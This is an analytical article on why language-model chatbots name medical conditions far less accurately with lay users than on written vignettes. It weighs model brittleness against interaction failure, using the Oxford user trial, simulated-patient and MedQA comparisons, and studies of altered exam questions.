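# Why medical chatbots do worse with patients than on written cases: model brittleness or interaction failure

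## The gap and the two explanations for it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do well on written medical cases but much worse when members of the public consult them about the same cases. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that three models working alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time.

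The vignette-to-practice gap is the drop in accuracy between a model answering written cases and the same or a similar model used by real people. There are two competing explanations. The first is that the models lack robust clinical competence and do well only when the input is clean and complete. The second is that the models have the competence, but it is lost in what the user tells the model, what the model asks, or what the user takes from the reply. Developers need better models if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, a better model might change very little, and they need to improve how the chatbot runs the conversation.

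### What doctors put in a vignette and what patients type

A vignette is a short written patient case, prepared by clinicians, with an agreed correct answer. For the Oxford trial, three doctors drafted ten vignettes from British clinical guidance. They revised each one until all three agreed on the best disposition, meaning the course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then read the cases and listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers pooled those lists into an answer key. Each case contained all the relevant facts in plain English, along with details of daily life and medical history that had no bearing on the problem.

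Other vignettes are even tidier. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined 60 cases that another group had used to test ChatGPT Health, a consumer product from OpenAI. The cases are written in the first person, as if by a patient, but they give exact symptom durations and counts of inhaler use, and half include vital signs and laboratory values with reference ranges. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that whoever wrote such a prompt has already done "the cognitive work of triage", or sorting cases by urgency.

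Patients rarely write like that. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) includes four test conversations composed to imitate how patients write, one of which opens "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Over the next three messages, the patient mentions thirst and tiredness, then a "sugar problem" and a skipped shot, then belly pain, breathing that is "kinda weird" and a plan to go to sleep. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone short of insulin. A vignette of the same case would put the diabetes, missed insulin, vomiting and abnormal breathing into two lines, and the diagnosis would not be very hard. In the opening message, the patient mentions only the vomiting and wrongly guesses food poisoning.

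Hua and colleagues call this distance the preformulation gap. Doctors close it by taking a history, the questioning that turns a complaint into a case, and much of the diagnosis happens during that step. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 patients.

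Patients leave out facts that a written case would include, and they also misreport. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that patients describe sensations indirectly, run symptoms together and dwell on things that turn out not to matter. But unlike a written case, a patient can answer follow-up questions.

### Brittleness and interaction failure

Both explanations predate chatbots in human factors research, the study of how people and machines work together. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, has written about brittleness since the 1980s. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines it as a "rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system past the boundaries of what it can handle. Every system has such boundaries, because resources are finite and the world varies, so brittleness depends on how a system behaves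 when it reaches them. Woods calls the opposite property graceful extensibility, a system's ability to extend its capacity at those boundaries by bringing in new resources and priorities, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty event.

A model is brittle in this sense if a small change in wording causes a large, abrupt drop in its score. It would be brittle if, for example, its score fell from 95% to 40% because the patient wrote "sugar problem" where a doctor would write "diabetes", but not if it lost only a few points as the wording got messier.

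Woods (2025) describes a related danger in the slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, and traces it to a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A literal-minded machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it takes actions that would be right in a different situation. For example, sips of water and bland food are sensible advice for food poisoning but bad advice for someone with ketoacidosis.

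Interaction failure occurs when a model could give the correct answer if fully informed, but that answer is lost in the exchange with the user. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, described how this can happen with a hypothetical computer consultant whose designers care mainly about whether its solutions are usually correct. The user must gather data for the machine and filter out its bad solutions, with little help for either task. Woods warned that human and machine together might do no better than the machine alone, or even worse. The Oxford trial found this pattern when participants tried to name medical conditions.

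According to the brittleness explanation, vignette scores mostly measure medical knowledge, but leading models now go wrong mainly in applying that knowledge to a particular person. They do so even when no lay user (a person without clinical training) is involved. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, audited the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of several models. For the leading models, knowledge gaps and invented facts each made up roughly 0–8% of the errors, while failure to take the patient's context into account made up 35–48%. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found a similar split in medication reviews in British general practice. Of 178 failures across 148 patients, 14% were factual and 86% were failures of contextual reasoning, such as applying a standard protocol without adjusting it to the individual. On this view, the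 public in the Oxford trial exposed a weakness that the models already had.

Both sets of percentages are shares of failures, though. They measure which kind of mistake is most common when a model goes wrong, not how often it goes wrong. A model with this error profile could still be right nearly all the time.

The case for interaction failure starts from the trial itself. Accuracy fell sharply when people used the same models on the same cases, so the loss must come from the people and their exchange with the models. Flashman (2026) takes this position in the title of *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, and wants the public taught how to use the tools. The ketoacidosis conversation also supports it. Once the scripted patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all three models that Hua and colleagues tested recognised the danger and escalated their advice,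 so they had lacked that one fact, not the medical knowledge.

The weak point here is the phrase "the same cases". When a person relays the vignette, the model receives a shorter, rougher text in a different order, possibly with errors. The comparison therefore changes the input as well as adding a human, and brittleness to the changed input could explain the gap. People close to the trial differ in emphasis. The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), attributes the risk to the models' "inaccurate and inconsistent information", whereas Bean and colleagues single out user interactions as the challenge.

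### Three steps and a formula

For a consultation to work as intended, three things have to happen in order:

1. The relevant facts reach the model.
2. The model names the right answer, given those facts.
3. The user adopts that answer.

The first step is elicitation, in which the user volunteers the facts or the model asks for them. In the second, the model uses those facts to reach an answer. The third is uptake, in which the user has to recognise the correct part of the reply, believe it and act on it. A vignette test supplies the facts and leaves out uptake, so it measures only the second step, or model-alone accuracy.

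People can also reach the right answer without the model's help, so the full sum has two parts:

**P(final answer correct) = P(named) × P(adopted if named) + P(not named) × P(user gets there anyway)**

"Named" here means that the right answer appeared somewhere in the model's replies. P(named) covers the first two steps together, and it splits in the same way:

**P(named) = P(facts arrive) × P(named if they arrive) + P(facts missing) × P(named if they are missing)**

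A hypothetical example shows why the overall result cannot settle the dispute. Suppose a model scores 95% on vignettes. In conversation, it gets all the relevant facts 60% of the time. It names the right condition in 95% of those conversations and in 40% of the rest, so P(named) is 73%. If users adopt a correct answer 45% of the time, and identify the condition themselves in 10% of the cases where the model doesn't name it, about 36% end up right. The model's accuracy on complete inputs is still 95%, so the entire drop comes from interaction failure.

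Now suppose that patients always give the model the facts it needs, but their wording alone cuts its accuracy to 33%. Users adopt nine in ten of its correct answers and, as before, 10% of those who don't get a correct answer from the model still reach one. The total is again 36%, but this time the drop is almost entirely due to brittleness. Someone who sees only the 95% and the 36% cannot tell which explanation is right without also knowing the rates for the steps in between.

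Those terms also affect one another. Woods discusses earlier analyses that treat the machine and the human as two decision makers in series, whose joint performance depends on how their characteristics combine. If the machine is biased toward or against certain events, its output quickly loses value as evidence, even when it detects those events well. A chatbot that told everyone to go to hospital would flag every emergency, but its users might reasonably start ignoring its advice.

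The last term in the formula is also less independent than it looks. Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, had 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots plan flights with three versions of a computer tool. When the computer offered a suggestion early, it shaped how these professionals assessed the situation, and a poor suggestion could strongly influence them towards a poor decision. This can weaken the usual safeguard for a brittle system, which is to have a person make the final decision. If trained pilots are susceptible to this effect, worried patients probably are too. A wrong answer from the model may therefore make the user less likely to reach the right one, in which case part of the harm from brittleness comes from its effect on the user's judgement.

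### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations come apart when researchers change one thing at a time.

| Change | If brittleness explains the gap | If interaction failure explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The model gets the full facts in untidy wording | Accuracy drops sharply | Accuracy stays near the vignette score |
| (b) The same model has to ask questions | Small gain, since the answers come in untidy wording too | Large gain in how often the model names the right answer |
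| (c) A trained user replaces a lay one | Gain only where the user tidies the case or overrules the model | Large gain, both in the facts supplied and in uptake |
| (d) A stronger model replaces the old one | The gap narrows | The gap remains, unless the new model also asks and explains better |

Row (a) is the cleanest test because no user is present who could have caused the errors. Row (b) is nearly as useful because the model is held fixed, so an improvement can't come from extra medical knowledge. Row (c) is harder to interpret. A nurse who types in a case will write something close to a vignette, which helps a brittle model as much as one that had been given poor information.

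The issue in row (d) has a long history. In the abstract of his lecture *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods complains that since 1987 people have played down brittleness on the grounds that the next advance in AI would escape it, yet systems have kept collapsing. His examples include the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and a failure of the Texas energy system. These are very different from a chatbot reading a misspelt message, so the record is little more than a reason to test new models at the limits of what they can handle.

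Testing medical chatbots with real people is slow. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months before the trial's publication. The best evidence about users therefore usually comes from old models. A stronger model also tends to be better at conversation, so even a clear improvement with a newer model would be consistent with both explanations.

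### When the test produces the failure

Part of the gap may be a measurement artefact, an apparent failure or success that comes from a test's format or scoring, rather than brittleness or interaction failure. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models on an asthma case, three chose the correct urgency in 0–24% of runs when they had to reply with a letter from A to D, and in 100% when they could answer in their own words. But in a second study by the same researchers, on a different set of cases, models did better with a forced letter than with free text. The researchers caution that the models generate a new answer for each format, so their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

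An artefact can distort either score. The vignette score may be too high, for instance if a model that lists several conditions gets full credit when any one of them matches the key. The score with users may be too low, because someone who rightly goes to hospital but can't name the illness is marked wrong on a test that asks for the name. If a test allows only one reply, a model that would normally ask something first has its opening question marked as a final answer. If the gap is an artefact, scores should change when only the format or the marking changes, which the other two explanations don't predict.

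This is narrower than the complaint of Adam Mahdi, one of the Oxford researchers. Saey's *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes him as saying "We haven't been measuring what matters", by which he means that the field measured models without people. Even a test that measures the right thing can contain an artefact.

### The question nobody asked

The two explanations are hardest to separate when a model fails to ask for information it needs. In the vomiting case, none of the three models that Hua and colleagues tested without special instructions asked in its first reply about chronic illness or regular medication, which would have revealed the diabetes. This fits the definition of interaction failure, because the models gave the right advice once they knew about the diabetes. It also fits brittleness, because the input was incomplete, as real inputs are, and the models treated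 the case as a routine stomach upset.

Results from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a triage benchmark for patient-facing models, also fit both explanations. Accuracy was 66.9% in rounds where the model had enough information and 33.5% in rounds where it did not. One can attribute the difference to the missing information itself, or to the models' poor ability to notice that it was missing, which is a clinical skill. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients precisely because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

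Whether the model or the interaction is at fault is partly a question of labels, so no experiment can settle it. But an experiment can record, for each lost answer, whether the needed fact reached the model and, if not, whether the model's messages included a question about it. If they didn't, the failure belongs to the first step of the chain and is the model's, despite its medical knowledge.

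## The Oxford trial: where correct answers were lost

In the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues saved every conversation, so they could check whether a correct condition came up in the chat before the user gave a final answer. This let them distinguish cases where the model never named a correct condition from cases where it named one but the user didn't adopt it.

### How the trial worked

Between 21 August and 14 October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person received £2.25. Most had no medical training, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

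Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, and balanced the groups to resemble the national population. There were 340 people in the GPT-4o group, 343 in the Llama 3 group, 314 in the Command R+ group and 301 in the control group. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model the public was most likely to use. Meta's Llama 3 has openly available weights, which makes it a likely basis for specialised medical tools, and Cohere's Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the NHS website.

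Each participant played the patient in up to two of the ten scenarios, until every group had produced 600 responses. The conditions ranged from a common cold, hay fever and tinnitus to gallstones, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants with a chatbot had to message it at least once per scenario and could continue for as long as they liked. All participants then had to say which healthcare service they needed and why, naming every condition they considered relevant. They could see both questions throughout.

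A disposition counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice, so random guessing would score 20%. The rule for conditions was looser: an answer was correct if any listed condition appeared in the doctors' key, with no penalty for wrong guesses. The matching software allowed for misspellings, and in 200 answers that the researchers checked by hand, it made two false matches and missed two correct ones.

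For the model-alone scores, Bean and colleagues gave each model the text of each scenario 60 times and asked it the same questions.

### Before and after the model names the condition

Bean and colleagues plot the users' final scores for each model, but their text gives only a ceiling of 34.5%. The individual scores must be close to that ceiling. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* quotes the study's 2025 preprint, which put the control group at 47.0%. In the published article, the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users combined. Dividing odds of 47 to 53 by 1.76 gives the chatbot users a score of 33.5%. If the three chatbot groups average 33.5% and none exceeds 34.5%, none can be below 31.5%.

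| Relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Named by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| In the user's final answer | 31.5–34.5% | 31.5–34.5% | 31.5–34.5% | about 33.5% |
| Points lost before naming | 29.0 | 32.2 | 17.6 | 26.3 |
| Points lost after naming | 31.2–34.2 | 32.5–35.5 | 38.7–41.7 | about 35 |

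On average, accuracy falls by about 61 points between the model alone and the user's final answer. About 26 of those points are lost when the model doesn't name a relevant condition during the conversation, and 35 are lost when it names one but the user's final answer doesn't include it.

The later loss is the trial's best evidence for interaction failure. Brittleness can't directly explain it, because by then the model has given the right answer. But the models made that answer hard to pick out. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were in the doctors' key. Users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were in the key. If users had been able to tell good suggestions from bad ones, their percentage would have been much higher than the models'.

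The formula from the previous section gives an average adoption rate of at most 49% (33.5 divided by 68.6). This maximum assumes that no user found a correct condition unless the model named it. If 10% of the users whose model never named one still found one, the adoption rate falls to 44%. If those users did as well as the control group, it falls to 27%.

If the models had named a relevant condition as often in conversation as they did alone, and users had still adopted 49% of correct answers, about 46% of users would have been right, roughly the same as the control group without a chatbot. If the models had done no better in conversation but users had adopted every correct answer, at least 69% would have been right. For these models, at least, getting users to adopt correct answers would have helped more than getting the models to name relevant conditions more often.

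Of the three models, Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions on its own but had the highest naming rate in conversation. Its users still finished with the fewest relevant conditions on their lists, between 0.34 and 0.43 per response, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for users of GPT-4o. The ranking of the models by naming rate is uncertain because the margins of error are about six points either way, which is wider than one would expect from 600 conversations. But there is no sign that naming the condition more often helped the people who used Command R+.

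Chatbot users were significantly worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. If the conversations had merely failed to help, the two groups should have done about equally well. People may have used the chatbot instead of a better source, such as the NHS website. Or its wrong suggestions may have led them away from answers they would otherwise have reached, as poor suggestions did with the pilots and dispatchers in Smith's flight-planning experiment. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the chatbot users also relied less on search engines.

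Press accounts have misreported some of these figures. VentureBeat reports that the control group was 76% more likely to identify the right conditions, but 76% is the difference in odds. The control group was actually about 40% more likely to identify them. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, a column for The BMJ, writes that chatbots dealing with real people reach the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases. That is roughly the users' score, and the chatbots themselves named a relevant condition about twice as often.

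### What went wrong in the conversations

The loss that occurs before the model names a condition is harder to interpret. Bean and colleagues take it as a sign that users and models failed to exchange necessary information. To check, they read 30 transcripts, one picked at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked.

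That leaves nine of the 30 conversations in which the model never got the missing details. In one incomplete conversation, about a case of gallstones, the user told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, sometimes caused vomiting and seemed to follow a takeaway, but didn't mention where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the user adopted that answer. This looks like a failure to draw out the missing details, although attacks of pain and vomiting after a takeaway are arguably enough to put gallstones on a list of possibilities.

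The transcripts show that facts went missing, but 30 transcripts are too few to establish that nothing else kept the models from naming a relevant condition. Facts were missing in nine of them, or 30%. If that share held across all conversations, and the models kept their usual 94.9% accuracy in the rest, they must have named a relevant condition in only about 7% of the conversations with missing facts. That seems too low, given that the conditions were mostly common ones and the models usually suggested more than one. Something else, such as trouble with the wording, would have to be part of the explanation. But with such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be as high as 48%. The models would then need to be right in 40% of the incomplete conversations, which is quite believable.

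The conversations also contain mistakes by the models. In two conversations, the model began with a correct answer and then added incorrect ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other) instead of considering the symptoms broadly. One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line, although all the participants were in the UK. These failures support the brittleness explanation, since extra or incidental details made the models' answers worse.

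The best-known example is a pair of conversations about the subarachnoid haemorrhage case. Bean and colleagues report that both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had written that the headache came on suddenly.

This example supports both explanations. Sudden onset is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the first user had left out the most important fact. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which is in the doctors' key for this scenario, and a dark room is bad advice for that too. GPT-4o's reply to the first user was therefore wrong even on the facts it had. Switching from emergency care to self-care over one word is also the kind of abrupt change that defines brittleness.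 Still, this is only one pair, and a language model may give different answers to the same message.

Some users made the models' task harder. Several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which narrowed the possible replies. One appears to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later. Two talked about the model as if it were a person when explaining their decisions, and one of them was swayed by how confident it seemed. Others did well, including one who steered Llama 3 back to a correct conclusion after it misread the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone.

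General distrust of chatbots does not seem to explain the poor uptake. In the survey after the task, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions.

### Choosing the right level of care

For disposition, much more of the failure came from the models themselves. Given the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%, for an average of 56.3%. Users of each model were right less than 44.2% of the time. The models alone therefore fell almost 44 points short of a perfect score, and users scored at least 12 points below the models' average. On these figures, roughly three quarters of the shortfall was not due to the interaction.

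These models did badly even on clean and complete cases, so this isn't brittleness in Woods's sense either. Either they were not good at judging urgency, or having to pick one of five options hid some of their ability.

The gap was 12 points overall but varied widely between models. GPT-4o's users scored at least 20 points below GPT-4o alone, and Command R+'s users scored at least 11 points below their model. For Llama 3 the gap was about five points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4o had the best judgement alone but also the largest gap, and its users ended up no better than anyone else. One would expect this if the conversation were the bottleneck, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

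Users of all three models did about as well on disposition as the control group. Across all four groups, 43.0% of responses were correct, and people tended to under-triage, rating cases as less urgent than they were. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 leaned slightly towards more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not significant. The control group was better at spotting the more serious "red flag" conditions, by a factor of 1.57.

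### Long lists and short lists

The scoring rule for conditions may exaggerate the gap. Because one match is enough and wrong guesses are not penalized, a longer list is more likely to be marked correct. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that users listed 1.33 conditions on average, so the rule came close to requiring a single correct answer. The models working alone, by contrast, had to name all the conditions they considered relevant, and the article does not report the average length of their lists.

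Longer lists could, in principle, produce the whole difference between the models' scores alone and in conversation, without any missing facts or confusing wording. In conversation, 34.0% of the conditions the models named were correct. By a rough calculation, if each condition had an independent 34% chance of being correct, a list of 2.21 conditions would include at least one correct one about 60% of the time, not far from the 69% Bean and colleagues observed. A list of seven would do so about 95% of the time, which matches the models' score when they worked alone.

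That probably gives the objection too much weight, because a model's seventh guess is likely to be worse than its first, and the transcripts contain real omissions. But the model was invited to give a full list when it was tested alone, while a user who asks "could this be stress?" isn't inviting one. Some of the 26 points lost before naming may come from that difference in the question.

List length also matters after the model has named a correct condition. Users wrote down about 60% as many conditions as the models had suggested. When a model named any correct conditions, it named about 1.1 on average, so the user usually had one right answer to keep or lose. If users had kept 60% of the suggestions at random, about 41% of users would have been marked correct. On this estimate, shortening the list at random would account for 27 of the 35 percentage points lost after naming.

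This could be a measurement artefact or a failure of uptake. The question asked for all relevant conditions, so users had no need to leave any out, and someone who drops a brain haemorrhage from the list has lost something important. But a person who hears that a headache could be migraine or meningitis, goes straight to hospital and writes down only "migraine" has got what they needed from the chatbot, however the answer is scored.

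List length can't fully explain the lost answers. For disposition, the model and the user each give exactly one answer, yet GPT-4o's users still scored at least 20 points lower than the model did alone. List length also doesn't obviously explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, since both groups wrote their own lists under the same rule.

### Simulated users and exam questions

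Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. They told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, put its scenario into lay language, invent no symptoms and keep its messages reasonably short. In each of 300 conversations, it consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which is well above the human score but below the 94.7% GPT-4o scored when it received the same scenarios and answered directly. Measured against the models' average of 94.9%, about 34 of the 61 points lost with human participants were also lost with simulated patients, so boredom, carelessness and low pay can't explain that part of the gap.

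The 34 points should not all be attributed to brittleness, however. A simulated patient that has to be brief will also leave things out, and a model pretending to know no medicine may fail to recognise a correct suggestion. The 60.7% measures only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the consulted model failed to name the condition or the simulated patient failed to adopt it. But human failings can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy also falls when both parties to the conversation are language models.

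The simulated patients scored 57.3% on disposition, about the same as the models alone, whereas real users scored at least 12 points lower than the models. GPT-4o, which played the patients, may have used medical judgement that a layperson lacks.

The simulations also poorly predicted which scenarios would cause trouble. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right disposition either every time or never, while real people varied much more. For each model, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating real people's scores to simulated patients' scores across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients' scores rose by ten points, real people's scores did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for disposition and between −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions, the latter showing essentially no relationship. The margins of error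 are wide with only ten scenarios, but nobody could have used these simulations to find the dangerous cases in advance.

The models' exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did when using them. The researchers selected 236 multiple-choice questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. They compared each model's score on a topic with the score of the people who had used that model on the matching scenario. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of 30 for disposition. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

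This comparison does little to show which explanation is right. An exam question, like a vignette, tests only the model, so both explanations predict a high score. The coverage is also uneven, with 40 questions on pneumonia but only 10 on subarachnoid haemorrhage and 6 on tinnitus. The comparison does confirm that the models had relevant medical knowledge, and that users did not reliably do better on topics the models knew more about.

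### Role-play, old models and late additions

The participants were not ill, and The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* points out that people acting from a script may not communicate as sick people do. It is hard to know which way this biases the result. Participants had a complete, readable account of the case, which real patients never have, and they were not frightened or in pain. But real patients can answer questions about symptoms that aren't in the script, and they have much more reason to answer carefully than someone earning £2.25. Since the control group worked under the same conditions, role-play is a better explanation for the low scores overall than for the difference between the groups.

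The Decoder also objects that the researchers used the models through a programming interface, without the system instructions that shape how a consumer product such as ChatGPT behaves. If those instructions would have made the models ask more questions or explain themselves better, the trial understates how much chatbots were helping the public at the time.

A more serious limitation is that the trial tested models from 2024, which have since been replaced by far stronger ones. None of the three was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance, but they doubt that higher benchmark scores will necessarily carry over to real users. The models alone already scored about 95% on conditions, so more medical knowledge could add very little there, although their disposition scores had much more room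 to improve.

Newer models do not necessarily take a better history either. In simulated consultations, *AIPatient Arena* (2026) found that GPT-4o failed to cover the patient's past medical history at a rate of 0.656, compared with 0.871 for GPT-5 and 0.928 for GPT-5.5, although the newer models repeated themselves less. Because the patients were simulated, the result can't show how the Oxford trial would turn out today, but it is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away. Later experiments, such as *SymptomAI* (2026), have studied chatbots designed specifically to assess symptoms.

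The researchers preregistered the human experiment but added the model-alone tests later to help understand its results. Preregistration therefore covers the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, but not the vignette-to-practice gap. The researchers also asked the models about disposition and conditions separately, because in early tests the models were less likely to follow the multiple-choice format when given both questions at once. Users answered both together. These choices seem unlikely to produce a 61-point gap, but they could affect how long the models' lists were, and so how much of the gap appears before the chatbot names a condition.

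A few practical problems had less bearing on the outcome. The team had to replace 98 participants and change its rule for when to stop collecting data because two of the models timed out. Another 101 people dropped out after the opening survey, but in similar numbers from each group. *Publisher Correction* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) fixed the axis labels on one chart and changed no results.

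### How the researchers read their own results

Bean and colleagues mostly favour interaction failure. They describe the transmission of information between user and model, in both directions, as a particular point of failure, and note that doctors given language models have also done worse than the models alone. Mahdi, one of the senior researchers, told Saey that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the clinical side, was more critical of the technology. In *Bot-ched advice*, Blackburn (2025) quotes her as surprised by how badly the chatbots did with patients. Payne compares their exam results to passing a driving theory test.

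The problems the researchers identified include model brittleness as well as interaction failure. A summary from the University of Oxford lists three: users often didn't know what to tell the model, the models gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and they mixed good information with bad in a way that users struggled to untangle. The second problem is brittleness. The third is a failure by users to take up good information, but the models contributed to it.

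Bean and colleagues' emphasis also seems to have changed between the preprint and the published article. In the preprint, which The Decoder quotes, they expected that a medical chatbot for the public would have to request information proactively, so that users would not need the expertise to guide the conversation. In the corresponding sentence of the published article, they expect that models will first have to become more consistent. This shifts the problem from elicitation towards brittleness. They still call for models that can interview patients as doctors do, so they have changed their priority without dropping the earlier concern.

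Other doctors have also interpreted the result as an interaction failure. BJGP Life's *AI in primary care*, a commentary for general practitioners, describes a breakdown in communication and "not simply a failure of knowledge". This fairly describes what happened after the models named a relevant condition. It is less certain to explain the 26 points lost before that, because missing facts, awkward wording and a different question all changed the model's input at once.

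Bean and colleagues have released the conversations and their code, so others could try to separate these causes. They could mark which relevant facts reached the model in all 1,800 chatbot conversations, instead of 30. They could also take each participant's messages, add the missing facts in the same informal style and ask the model for every condition it considers relevant. If the models then returned to about 95%, missing facts and the way users put their questions would explain the early loss, whereas a score still near 69% would mean the wording itself was the problem.

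## Altered exam questions and real records: testing the model with no user present

The most direct way to look for brittleness is to alter a case in a way that wouldn't make it harder for a competent doctor, then give it straight to a model. If the alteration removes blood results needed for the diagnosis, the model should do worse, and the same confident answer would be more worrying than a drop in accuracy.

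### "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, the exam benchmark that the Oxford team also used, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions, and the researchers dropped the other 32. Six models answered the 68 questions in their original and altered forms, writing out their reasoning each time.

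Bedi and colleagues print an example question whose correct answer was "Reassurance". In an invented question of the same type, a parent brings in a thriving baby who spits up a little milk after feeds, and the options for the next step are an X-ray, an acid-blocking drug, surgery and reassurance. A model might choose reassurance by reasoning that the baby is healthy, or because descriptions like this one usually go with that word in its training data. In the altered version, "None of the other answers" replaces "reassurance". The baby is still healthy, so a model that reasons about the case should reject the X-ray, the drug and the surgery, while one that was matching the description to a familiar answer might choose the drug.

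| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models lost 12.5 points on average and the other four lost 33.8. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each got 63 of the 68 original questions right, but on the altered versions they got 57 and 40. Nobody could have predicted that difference from their exam scores. (Some press reports give different drops for individual models. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, for example, has Claude falling further than GPT-4o. The article's text and table disagree on this, and only the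 table's figures fit the before-and-after scores.)

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that a system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in clinics, where unfamiliar cases are common. The claim about clinics goes well beyond the evidence, because the altered questions described the same patients and changed only the answer options, which people who consult a chatbot don't provide.

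The models may also have scored lower because MedQA questions normally have a specific right answer among the options, so a person or model that has practised on them has some reason to avoid "None of the other answers". Doctors might do worse on the altered questions too, but Bedi and colleagues didn't test any. They also didn't try putting the phrase in place of a wrong option, which would have shown whether its presence alone lowers the models' scores. The altered questions may also be ambiguous. Exam questions often ask for the best option, and removing it can leave a second-best one that a reasonable doctor would accept. This is presumably why 32 questions failed the check. Only one clinician judged the 68 that passed, and if that clinician was wrong about just three of them, half of DeepSeek-R1's drop could disappear.

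But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because all six models answered the same 68 questions and GPT-4o got 24 fewer of the altered versions right than DeepSeek-R1. At least that much of GPT-4o's loss must come from the model itself.

### Newer models and other alterations

Bedi and colleagues ran their test in March and April 2025. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* pointed out that newer reasoning models might do better, and they probably do. The closest thing to a rerun is *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026), which includes a test of four models on 100 MedQA questions. When the researchers removed the correct option and told GPT-5.5 it could decline to answer, it still chose a wrong option 12% of the time, compared with 6% on the original questions. GPT-4o got 51% of Bedi's altered questions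 wrong, so this looks like a big improvement, although the set-ups differ. It is less clear that GPT-5.5 beats DeepSeek-R1, which got 16% wrong, because the margin of error on GPT-5.5's figure runs from 7% to 20%.

The researchers also removed the context from the question and left the options in place. GPT-5.5 then chose a wrong answer 17% of the time, even though it was again invited to abstain. This failure is arguably more relevant to someone typing a vague first message into a chatbot.

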